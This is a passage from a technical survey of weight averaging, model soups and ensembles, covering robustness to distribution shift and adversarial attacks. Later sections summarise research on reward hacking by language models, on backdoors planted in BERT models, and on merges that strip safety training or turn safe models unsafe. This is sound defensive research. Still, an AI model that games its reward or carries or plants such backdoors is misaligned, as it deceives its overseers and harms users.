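The analysis also suggests when averaging weights should beat averaging predictions. In the model of Lin and colleagues, a network selects features and then multiplies them by classifier weights. If two networks both use a feature, adding their weights doubles both the feature and its classifier weight, so it counts four times as much as a feature that only one network uses. Adding their predictions makes it count only twice as much. Because weight averaging puts more emphasis on shared features, it does better than an ensemble if the networks mostly share reliable features such as shape, and worse if they mostly share spurious ones.

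### Ensembles and larger single models

Networks with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better under distribution shift too, so a method can improve accuracy on shifted data without doing anything special for robustness. Taori and colleagues introduced a measure called effective robustness to separate the two effects. They first fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on ordinary data. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its accuracy beyond that prediction:

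$$\rho(f) = \operatorname{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\operatorname{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose that models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically score 60% on shifted data, and models with 84% typically score 65%. If a method raises a model's ordinary accuracy from 80% to 84% and its accuracy on shifted data from 60% to 66%, it has improved accuracy under shift by 6 points but effective robustness by only 1 point.

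In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) applied this test to prediction ensembles. They compared ensembles of four networks with 137 single models for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. The shifted data included new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, photographs from another source, and images with blur, fog and other corruptions. The ensembles were more accurate than their members on these images, but they fell on the same line as the single models. Ensembles that combined different architectures also fell on this line, so their greater diversity gave no effective robustness.

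In one comparison, an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets had the same Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) as one wider network, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set. Ensembling and using a wider network also tended to improve predictions on the same images, and their gains had a correlation of 0.76 across the newer test set.

This is compatible with the decomposition, which compares an average with its own members, whereas Abe and colleagues compare it with a better single model. Their result means that an ensemble has no advantage under these shifts over one larger network trained to the same ordinary accuracy. They didn't test averaged weights, although a weight average that behaves like an ensemble would presumably give a similar result.

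Disagreement among ensemble members is also not a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. The members disagreed more on shifted images, but only because their individual predictions were less certain. When individual predictions were equally uncertain for ordinary and shifted images, disagreement was nearly the same on both.

### Interpolating towards the pretrained model

The members of these ensembles were all trained on the same data. When a fine-tuned model is averaged with its pretrained starting point, one of the two was trained on much broader data. CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning by choosing the caption that best fits an image, such as "a photo of a lemon", which is called zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet but often less accurate on sketches, renditions and unusual photographs.

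About six months before model soups, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a simple remedy called WiSE-FT. They interpolate between the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The table shows a large CLIP model's results on ImageNet and its mean result across five shifted test sets. In the last two rows, only the final layer was fine-tuned.

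| Model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Halfway ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Final layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Halfway, final layer only | 83.7% | 75.9% |

The interpolated model scored 0.6 points higher than the fully fine-tuned model on ImageNet and 8.3 points higher under shift. A general rise in accuracy can't plausibly explain such an uneven improvement, so this is strong evidence of robustness to these particular shifts. Wortsman and colleagues also found improvements of 1.7 to 23.2 points on six other shifts, including satellite images from different regions and small changes between video frames, while accuracy on unshifted data fell by at most 0.3 points.

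The results for the final layer show that part of the benefit doesn't depend on the loss landscape between the networks. The class scores are linear in that layer's weights, so the weight average and the ensemble are identical. Under shift, the halfway model still beat both of the models it averaged. Wortsman and colleagues found that the pretrained model had larger margins between its top two scores on shifted images, while the fine-tuned model had larger margins on ImageNet. Each model therefore had more influence on the average where it was more accurate.

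The fine-tuned model can also have too much influence. Lin and colleagues looked at predicted probabilities rather than raw scores and found that fine-tuned models were badly overconfident on shifted data. On a set of difficult photographs, one model's average confidence was over 70%, but its accuracy was only 37%. Two changes to fine-tuning that discourage overconfidence raised the interpolated model's mean accuracy on five shifted test sets from 63.0% to 64.9%. These changes also made the fine-tuned model itself more accurate, but dividing the original fine-tuned weights by a constant improved the interpolated model nearly as much, which suggests that overconfidence was the main problem.

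Interpolation also makes the choice of fine-tuning settings less risky. Two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under shift differed by up to 8 points. Wortsman and colleagues found no setting of ordinary fine-tuning that beat the best interpolated models. Only a moving average of the weights during fine-tuning came close, and that average includes weights from near the pretrained model.

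However, the halfway point isn't always a good choice. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that it was no longer close to the best after fine-tuning on partly hidden images. The paper suggests that this training may move the weights out of the basin that pretrained and ordinary fine-tuned models share.

### Model Stock and plain averages

Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, found that fine-tuned models perform better the closer their weights are to the centre of the region where such models lie. A soup approaches that centre by averaging many models. Model Stock approximates it with only two fine-tuned models, by interpolating between their average and the pretrained model, using a separate proportion for each layer.

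Moving towards the pretrained model can bring the weights closer to the centre. Suppose, for example, that two fine-tuned models and the pretrained model are each at a distance of 1 from the centre, in perpendicular directions. The squared distance from the centre is 1 for each model and 0.5 for the midpoint of the two fine-tuned ones. It falls to 0.33 a third of the way from that midpoint to the pretrained model, because the pretrained model acts as a third independent estimate of the centre.

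In *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, Buades and Lisani (2026) compared these approaches using two copies of a smaller CLIP model, both fine-tuned on ImageNet. The shifted test sets contain difficult photographs (ImageNet-A), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches | Mean of the three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
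| Pretrained | 63.3% | 31.8% | 67.7% | 42.2% | 47.2% |
| Fine-tuned, first copy | 78.2% | 23.8% | 58.7% | 41.4% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuned, second copy | 78.4% | 25.0% | 59.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% |
| Plain average of the copies | 79.0% | 26.0% | 61.3% | 43.5% | 43.6% |
| Model Stock | 79.7% | 32.4% | 67.1% | 47.1% | 48.9% |

On the mean of the three shifts, the plain average scored 3.6 points below the pretrained model. Fine-tuning had lowered the two copies' scores by an average of 5.7 points, and averaging the copies recovered 2.0. The plain average did better than the pretrained model only on sketches. It beat both fine-tuned copies on every test set, so a comparison with them alone would make it look robust.

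The decomposition suggests why. Both copies learned from the same images, so they share much of the damage from fine-tuning, and averaging can't remove the shared part. More copies would probably help only a little. In the formula for squared error, the gain from averaging $M$ copies is proportional to $1 - 1/M$, so infinitely many copies gain only twice as much as two. If accuracy behaved the same way, the mean would reach about 45.6%, still below the pretrained model.

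Model Stock did better than the pretrained model on average, though not on ImageNet-R. It uses the same two copies as the plain average, so the extra 5.3 points must come from including the pretrained weights. The comparison doesn't show whether these weights help by bringing the model closer to the centre of the fine-tuned models or by restoring abilities that fine-tuning had damaged.

Buades and Lisani also searched for better combinations of the same three models by trying points nearer to and further from the pretrained weights. When they chose the combination by its accuracy on held-out ImageNet images, it scored 79.5% on ImageNet and 47.5% under shift. When they instead chose it using a fifth of the sketches and tested it on the rest, it scored 77.2% on ImageNet and 51.9% under shift. The second method requires labelled examples from a shifted distribution, but it also improved accuracy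 on the two shifted test sets not used in the selection. On ImageNet-A, for example, accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 30.6% for the combination chosen on ordinary images.

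## Robustness to adversarial inputs

Attackers look for small changes to an input that make a particular model misclassify it. In most experiments on small images, an attack may change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps that raise the model's loss on the image while staying within this limit. AutoAttack is a stronger test that combines four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under a given attack.

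### From a change of input to a change of weights

Flatness can only help against attacks if we can translate a change of input into a change of weights. In a linear model the translation is exact. For example, with weights $w = (1, -1)$ and input $x = (2, 1)$, the score is $w^\top x = 1$. An attack that adds $(-0.6, 0.6)$ to the input lowers the score to −0.2, which changes the predicted class. Adding $(-0.48, -0.24)$ to the weights instead gives the same score. Both changes are 38% as long as the vectors they are added to. If the loss on this input stays low under every weight change of that relative size, it also stays low under every attack of the same relative size.

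In a deep network, only the first layer receives the input directly. The last layer receives features, which needn't change in proportion to the input. Suppose the network computes the feature $\phi(x) = x + 100\max(0, x - 1)$. Increasing the input by 22%, from 0.9 to 1.1, raises the feature from 0.9 to 11.1. The last layer's weight would have to grow more than twelvefold to have the same effect, and flatness doesn't measure the effect of weight changes that large. The feature has a slope of 1 around $x = 0.9$, so measurements there can't detect the steep part above $x = 1$.

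### Sharpness at the last layer

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, work out how much of the linear argument survives. They study the last layer of a classifier and measure its relative sharpness, which is the simplified form of relative flatness (squared weight norm times trace). For a single input it is

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \cdot \sum_{j} \hat y_j (1 - \hat y_j) \cdot \|\phi(x)\|^2,$$

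where $\hat y_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. The correct label doesn't appear. It enters the usual classification loss only through the score of the correct class, which is linear in the last layer's weights and so has no curvature.

With two classes and a confidence of 0.99, the sum is $2 \cdot 0.99 \cdot 0.01 = 0.0198$. With a confidence of 0.6 it is 0.48, about 24 times as much. The sum doesn't depend on which label is correct, so a network that is 99% confident is equally flat by this measure whether it is right (a loss of 0.01) or wrong (a loss of 4.6).

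### A small safe radius

To get a guarantee, Walter and colleagues assume that the layers before the last one stretch distances by at most a factor $L$, that the feature vector has length at least $r$, and that inputs have length at most 1. An attack of length $\delta$ then moves the features by at most a fraction $L\delta/r$ of their length. With $k$ classes and $m$ features, the loss on that input rises by at most

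$$\frac{\delta^2 L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\delta^3}{24 r^3}\,k m L^6.$$

A flatter network has a smaller first term, but the second term doesn't depend on $\kappa$. Even a perfectly flat network therefore has a limited safe radius. If we tolerate a rise in loss of 1, the radius is

$$\frac{r}{L^2}\Big(\frac{24}{km}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

For ten classes, 512 features and $L = r = 10$, the radius is about 0.017. The standard attack can move an image by 0.031 on the same scale, where an all-white image has length 1. Walter and colleagues don't intend the bound to be tight, and they expect $L$ to be large in realistic networks, which would shrink the radius further.

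The bound also assumes that the loss on the input has no slope, which is only approximately true even for a confident, correct answer. If the confidence is 0.99 and the margin between the two scores falls by 1, the loss rises by 0.017, and curvature accounts for only about 0.005 of this. The guarantee holds only near inputs where the sharpness has been measured, so it doesn't extend to new inputs.

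### Attacks that end in flat regions

Walter and colleagues tracked relative sharpness during PGD attacks on four convolutional architectures (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Sharpness rose as an attack proceeded, peaked around the point where the predicted class changed, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The attacked image ended in a flat region where the network confidently predicted the wrong class. They saw a similar rise and fall in examples of adversarial prompts against three language models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco.

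In a preliminary test, a threshold on sharpness distinguished attacked images from clean ones 92% of the time. An attacker who knew about the threshold could presumably evade it by stopping closer to the class boundary, where sharpness is higher.

In another experiment, Walter and colleagues made a network look flatter without making it more robust. They multiplied the last layer's weights by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted classes. Multiplying these weights by 100 in a ResNet-18 raised its measured robust accuracy under PGD from 0% to 93%, the same as its accuracy without an attack. But the attacked images made for the original network still fooled the scaled one every time. PGD had failed on the scaled network because its gradients were too small to follow, a problem known as gradient masking.

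Real robustness does not necessarily make the ordinary loss flatter. A ResNet-18 trained on adversarial images kept its predictions constant over distances about 20 times as large as a normally trained one did, but its Hessian trace was higher (1.0 compared with 0.6). Walter and colleagues attribute the higher trace to the model's lower confidence.

### Flatness of the adversarial loss

Adversarial training, the standard defence, attacks each training image and trains the network on the result. It minimises the adversarial loss,

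$$\rho(w) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x_i + \delta), y_i\big),$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The adversarial loss is also a function of the weights, so it has its own landscape, which can be sharp where the ordinary one is flat. Suppose an image has a margin of 6 between two classes, and an attack reduces it to 0. The curvature with respect to the margin is 0.0025 before the attack and 0.25 after it.

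Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared the flatness of the ordinary and adversarial loss for many adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. They added random noise to the weights, in proportion to the size of each layer's weights, recomputed the attacks for the changed network and measured the average rise in loss. The flatness of the adversarial loss had a correlation of 0.85 with robustness, measured as low adversarial loss on test images. The correlation was 0.27 for the flatness of the ordinary loss. When they replaced the random noise with the weight change that raised the adversarial loss most, the correlation was 0.54.

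So we have to measure the flatness of a loss that includes the inputs we want the model to withstand. However, part of the strong correlation comes from overfitting. Partway through adversarial training, robust accuracy typically starts to fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images. The table shows error under AutoAttack at the end of training and with early stopping, which keeps an earlier checkpoint. Sharpness is the average rise in adversarial loss, measured at the end of training.

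| Training | Error at the end | Error with early stopping | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 54.6% | 1.21 |
| With weight averaging | 60.0% | 53.0% | 1.28 |
| With softened labels | 61.2% | 54.0% | 0.65 |
| With Entropy-SGD, which seeks wide minima | 58.6% | 56.9% | 0.28 |
| With adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 53.6% | 0.35 |
| With extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 48.9% | 0.32 |

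Adversarial weight perturbation had an 8.5-point advantage over plain adversarial training at the end of training, but only a 1-point advantage with early stopping. Stutz and colleagues used 1,000 test images, so the 1-point difference could be due to chance. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest network in the table, but with early stopping it did worse than plain adversarial training. Some of these methods may avoid overfitting by finding flatter minima, but the correlation can't establish that.

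The correlation of 0.85 is also with adversarial loss rather than error. When the loss is above 2.3, the value for a uniform guess among ten classes, lowering it mostly makes wrong answers less confident. Softening labels nearly halved sharpness but reduced error by only 1.6 points.

Measuring the flatness of the adversarial loss requires attacking the network, and anyone who does that can measure robust accuracy directly. Flatness therefore adds little as a diagnostic, but it could still be a useful training objective.

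### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, train for a flat adversarial loss directly. Their method changes both the inputs and the weights for the worse:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|} \; \rho(w + v),$$

where $v_l$ is the change to layer $l$. In each step, the algorithm attacks the images in a batch and then does much the same as sharpness-aware minimisation, using the attacked images. The limit on the weight change is a fraction $\gamma$ of each layer's size, so rescaling the layers makes no difference.

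Wu and colleagues motivate the method with the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. After 200 epochs of plain adversarial training, a small ResNet had a robust accuracy of 84% on training images and 43% on test images. Among several training methods, those with a flatter adversarial loss tended to have a smaller gap. But early stopping, which had the flattest loss, didn't have the highest test robustness, because its robust accuracy was only about 60% even on training images.

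### Averaging during adversarial training

*MEAT* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for the best and last checkpoints.

| Training | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, last | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.6% | 42.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 53.5% | 52.2% | 29.4% | 29.1% |
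| Weight averaging | 52.8% | 49.9% | 28.8% | 25.2% |
| Median of weights | 55.2% | 54.3% | 30.6% | 27.4% |
| Weight averaging and stronger augmentation | 55.7% | 55.7% | 30.9% | 31.0% |

Averaging raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.2 points, while accuracy on clean images rose by only 1.3 points, from 85.2% to 86.6%. The gain in robustness to these attacks is much larger than a general improvement in accuracy would suggest.

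Flatness doesn't seem to explain why averaging lowers the error. In Stutz and colleagues' table, averaging lowered the error but slightly raised the average sharpness. Worst-direction sharpness fell from 6.5 to 6.0, but retraining the plain network once gave 5.1, so that drop is well within the variation between runs.

Averaging didn't stop the overfitting because the late checkpoints had all overfitted to the same training images. Hu and colleagues blame unusually large or small weights in the overfitted checkpoints and take the median of each weight instead of the mean. If a weight is 1 in four checkpoints and 6 in a fifth, the mean is 2 but the median is 1. The median gave better results, but on CIFAR-100 its robust accuracy still fell by 3.2 points between the best and last checkpoints, compared with 3.6 for the mean. Stronger augmentation prevented more of the decline.

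Pan and Yao (2026) also report higher robustness with averaging in *FastAT Benchmark*. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.5% with it. Accuracy on clean images fell from 85.4% to 82.4%, whereas it rose in Hu and colleagues' experiment, so the benchmark's two runs may also differ in another setting, such as the strong label softening used alongside averaging.

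### A collapse along a flat path

Attacking every training image with many steps takes a lot of computation, so fast adversarial training uses a single step. This sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks but still withstands the single-step attack.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the current weights and their exponential moving average every 100 batches during one case of catastrophic overfitting. Within 100 batches, the current weights' accuracy fell from 44% to 11% under ten-step PGD but rose from 73% to 80% on clean images. The averaged weights' accuracy under attack stayed between 44% and 46%.

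Pan then measured the training loss and robust accuracy along straight lines between the averaged and current weights. After the collapse, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along each line, but 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy was lost. Judged by the training loss, the two networks share a basin and the path between them is flat, yet only one of them is robust to the stronger attack.

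The moving average survives partly because it lags behind the current weights. With the decay rate Pan used, the weights in it are about 2,000 batches old on average, or roughly five epochs. But lag alone can't easily explain the longer-term results. Eleven earlier CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but the moving average collapsed in only four of them, 6 to 24 epochs later. On CIFAR-100, all nine averages eventually collapsed. Pan suggests that averaging cancels random drift in the weights but follows steady drift.

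He uses the average as a backup, resetting the weights to it when robust accuracy on validation images drops by more than 8 points. Without resets, two of four runs ended below 8% accuracy under AutoAttack. With them, all four ended above 50%, though only one of those runs triggered a reset. In two runs that were identical for the first 18 epochs, resetting at the first bad epoch led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while resetting one epoch later led to 7.9%, because by then the average had deteriorated too.

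### Soups of models robust to different attacks

A network that withstands one kind of attack may fail against another. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023) considers attacks limited by the largest change to any pixel value ($\ell_\infty$), the Euclidean length of the change ($\ell_2$) or the sum of the absolute changes ($\ell_1$). On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ attack can change a single value by 16 times as much as an $\ell_\infty$ attack can. But an $\ell_\infty$ attack can change all 3,072 values at once, for a total of up to eight times the $\ell_1$ limit.

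"Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts" trains a network to withstand one of three kinds of attack ($\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$), fine-tunes copies of it against the other two, and averages the weights in different proportions to make a "soup". Changing the proportions shifted robustness smoothly from one kind of attack to another, with no further training. The best soup was more robust to $\ell_2$ attacks than the network fine-tuned against them. For $\ell_\infty$ robustness on CIFAR-10, the best mixture was 90% of the original $\ell_\infty$ network and 10% of its $\ell_2$ copy. On ImageNet, moving the original network's weights directly away from those of the $\ell_2$ copy worked better than averaging the two.

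Averaging makes it easy to adjust the balance between kinds of robustness, but soups did less well when a network had to withstand all three attacks on the same image. The best soup withstood all three on 42.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on whichever of the three attacks was most harmful. All the robust ingredients had been through adversarial training, so the experiments don't suggest that averaging ordinary networks would protect them.

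There is less evidence on merged language models. *Mixup Model Merge* (2025) tested several with an attack that misspells words in the prompt. On judging the sentiment of film reviews, a merge of a general and a mathematics model fell only from 92.8% to 90.4%, but on judging whether sentences are grammatical, a merge of a mathematics and a code model fell from 72.9% to 31.4%. Merged models can therefore be fragile, but these scores do not show that merging caused the fragility.

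### Ensembles under attack

A prediction ensemble can be harder to attack than its members if they have different weaknesses. Suppose two linear classifiers each have a margin of 1 on an input, and each margin falls fastest along its own direction, at a rate of 1 per unit of distance. If the directions are perpendicular, the ensemble's margin falls at a rate of at most 0.71, so an attack must move the input 41% farther. If the directions are the same, the ensemble is no harder to attack than either member.

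Neural networks trained on the same data often share weaknesses, so attacks made for one can work on another. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, describes earlier findings on ensembles as mixed, with results that depended on the diversity of the members, the attack and how the ensemble was tested.

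Keeping several specialised models may also be unnecessary. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a single network that takes the expected attack strength as an extra input. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, it matched or beat a set of networks each trained for one attack strength, with 4.6% more weights than a single ordinary network.

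## Flaws that averaging keeps

On ColoredMNIST, averaging 20 networks barely helped, because they had all learned the same misleading link between colour and label.

1. Averaging cancels what differs between models and keeps what they share.
2. Models that people can average usually share a pretrained ancestor and much of their training data.
3. They may therefore share flaws, which averaging will keep.
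4. Flatness on the training distribution won't reveal such flaws, because models with and without them can agree there.

The earlier example, in which the features $u$ and $v$ are always equal in training but the right answer is $u$, illustrates the argument. Suppose that $u$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and that a model with weights $(a, b)$ predicts $au + bv$. The training loss and its Hessian are

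$$L = \tfrac12(a + b - 1)^2, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The model at $(1, 0)$ uses the right feature and the one at $(0, 1)$ uses the wrong one. Both have zero training loss and the same curvature, and no loss barrier separates them. If $v$ becomes independent of $u$ in deployment, the loss becomes $\tfrac12\big((a-1)^2 + b^2\big)$, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

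If a fraction $q$ of many such models use the wrong feature, their average sits at $(1-q, q)$ and has a loss of $q^2$ in deployment. The loss is 0.01 if one model in ten has the flaw and 0.81 if nine in ten have it. If they all have it, averaging changes nothing.

### Reward models with noisy labels

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers. It is trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a person or another AI prefers. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. After enough training, the language model may produce answers that score well without being good, a failure called reward hacking.

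Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model and averaged their weights. They extend Lin and colleagues' analysis of spurious features to a large number of runs. Suppose each run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. In a simplified two-layer network, the scores of an ensemble and of a weight average approach

$$r_{\text{ens}}(x) \approx y\sum_j p_j\,|z_j|^2, \qquad r_{\text{avg}}(x) \approx y\sum_j p_j^2\,|z_j|^2,$$

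where $y$ is the correct label (1 or −1) and $|z_j|^2$ is the strength of the feature. A feature that a fifth of the runs learn keeps 20% of its strength in the ensemble but only 4% in the weight average. A feature that every run learns keeps its full strength in both.

To test this, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the labels in a dataset of paired summaries. A model with the averaged weights of two reward models matched fewer of the swapped training labels than the average of their scores did. It was slightly less accurate on the unswapped training labels, but more accurate on summaries written by different language models. That gain was less than about one percentage point for the pair of reward models they plot.

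Runs trained on the same wrong labels don't always share the same flaws. When labels are swapped at random, no simple rule predicts which ones are wrong, so each run has to memorise them, and different runs seem to do so with different features. But a systematic error, such as a preference for long summaries, gives every run the same easy rule to learn.

Averaging also delayed reward hacking. Ramé and colleagues trained language models on the original labels and used a separate, larger reward model to check their progress. Its scores rose and then collapsed, but later when they averaged more reward models. Summaries from a language model trained with six averaged reward models beat those from one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten reward models delayed the collapse further but didn't improve the best result.

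Ramé and colleagues concede that if every reward model mostly rewards length, their average probably will too. The win rate might not show this, because the AI that labelled the training pairs also judged the final summaries. If it overrated long summaries, excessive length would raise the win rate.

Keeping reward models separate preserves information about where they disagree, which a weight average loses. Coste et al. (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested methods that trust a score less when the members of an ensemble disagree. Using these methods to pick the best of several answers practically eliminated reward hacking, even with 25% label noise. However, they can't detect a flaw that all the reward models share, because the models won't disagree about it.

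### Backdoors in a minority of models

A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker plants in a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, then gives the answer the attacker chose. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, planted five backdoors in copies of BERT that judge whether film reviews are positive. The table shows how often each trigger produced the attacker's answer.

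| Trigger | Backdoored model | Average with one clean model | Average of the five backdoored models | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 41.4% |

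Even without a backdoor, the clean model misjudges some of these reviews, so its figures are above zero. Averaging the five compromised models worked better than averaging one of them with a clean model, because each backdoor then came from one model in five instead of one in two. The average was also as accurate as the original models on ordinary reviews.

Whether a backdoor survives averaging depends on the number of models, how long each was trained, and where the clean models come from. When Arora and colleagues trained a backdoored model for nine passes over the data and a clean one for three, the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time on the average of the two. Longer training probably moves the weights further, which would give the backdoored model more influence. Adding one clean model trained on a different collection of film reviews left the rare-word trigger working 99.5% of the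 time, while adding three clean models trained on different collections reduced this to 13.1%.

The method assumes that the other models are clean or have different backdoors. If all the models descended from one compromised pretrained model, they could share a backdoor, and averaging them would probably keep it.

### Safety behaviour

Averaging can also dilute good behaviour. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) report that several popular ways of merging language models pass on misalignment as well as expertise. As a remedy, they generated examples of safe behaviour and of expert tasks and used them to guide the merge. The resulting models did well on both safety and the expert tasks.

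Averaging can weaken safe behaviour that only some of the models have, just as it can weaken a backdoor. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) interpolates between each of two chat models and its pretrained version. As the share of pretrained weights grew, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the level of the pretrained models, roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Chat training had made the models less toxic, and averaging diluted that change. The knowledge was presumably in both the chat and pretrained models, so averaging kept it.

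Merging can also add safe behaviour. Thakkar et al. (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*, combined the weight changes from specialist training with those from alignment training. This made medical and financial versions of Llama 3 much safer with little or no loss of expertise. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the same arithmetic can remove safety training.

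Weaknesses that models inherit from the same pretrained model are harder to reduce by averaging. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merged models still refused nearly all plainly harmful requests but kept the pretrained model's vulnerability to attack.

Averaging can even produce a flaw that none of the original models shows. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrates that an attacker can prepare models that behave safely on their own but not after merging. Testing each original model is therefore not enough to establish that the merged model is safe.

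### Different shortcuts from one ancestor

Models with a common ancestor can also have different flaws. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the last layer. Many relied on a shortcut, accepting the second sentence if all its words appear in the first. Such a model wrongly accepts that "the doctor called the nurse" follows from "the nurse called the doctor".

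Juneja and colleagues used ordinary sentences to measure the largest loss barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of copies. The copies formed two clusters, with larger barriers between clusters than within them. The table shows each cluster's mean accuracy.

| Cluster | Ordinary sentences | Sentences on which the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller (12 copies) | 83.9% | 9.6% |

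The two clusters were almost equally accurate on ordinary sentences but differed in how they handled unusual ones. Barriers between the clusters in the loss on ordinary data were a much better guide to accuracy on the unusual sentences than the worst-direction sharpness around each model.

Both clusters contain flawed models, though. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the unusual sentences, so both clusters mostly rely on the shortcut. Juneja and colleagues also interpolated between pairs of the five worst copies. Loss on the unusual sentences fell towards the midpoint between each pair, but accuracy didn't consistently rise. The averaged models had probably become less confident in the same wrong answers.

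Results on other tasks were less clear. Among copies trained to recognise duplicate questions, the clusters differed only slightly on a test with reordered words (scores of 0.436 and 0.424). Among 48 copies trained to judge grammar, only one had large barriers to the others, and that copy did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources. Anyone who kept only the models that average well together would have discarded it. RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters.

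Training the last layer first, as in Diverse Weight Averaging and WARM, makes models easier to average but also more alike. When Juneja and colleagues did this with BERT, the loss barriers between models shrank and the models no longer clustered strongly.

### Cues that survive fine-tuning

To control which features networks used, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while those trained on the originals ignored it. Curved paths of low loss joined the two kinds of network, but the straight lines between them had barriers, and reordering the hidden units did not remove the barriers.

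They conjecture that two networks separated by a barrier that no symmetry can remove must rely on different features. They show that this holds for a simplified network with one hidden layer, and their experiments on larger networks agree with it.

Two models can use different features and still have no barrier between them, as on the line from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ in the example with $u$ and $v$. A barrier is therefore evidence that two models may have different flaws, but the absence of a barrier doesn't show that they have the same ones.

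Lubana and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning stops a network from relying on a bad cue. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with boxes on 60% of the images, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows test accuracy. In the last column, the box indicates the labelled class but the picture behind it is chosen at random, so a high figure means the network follows the box.

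| Fine-tuning | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Low learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

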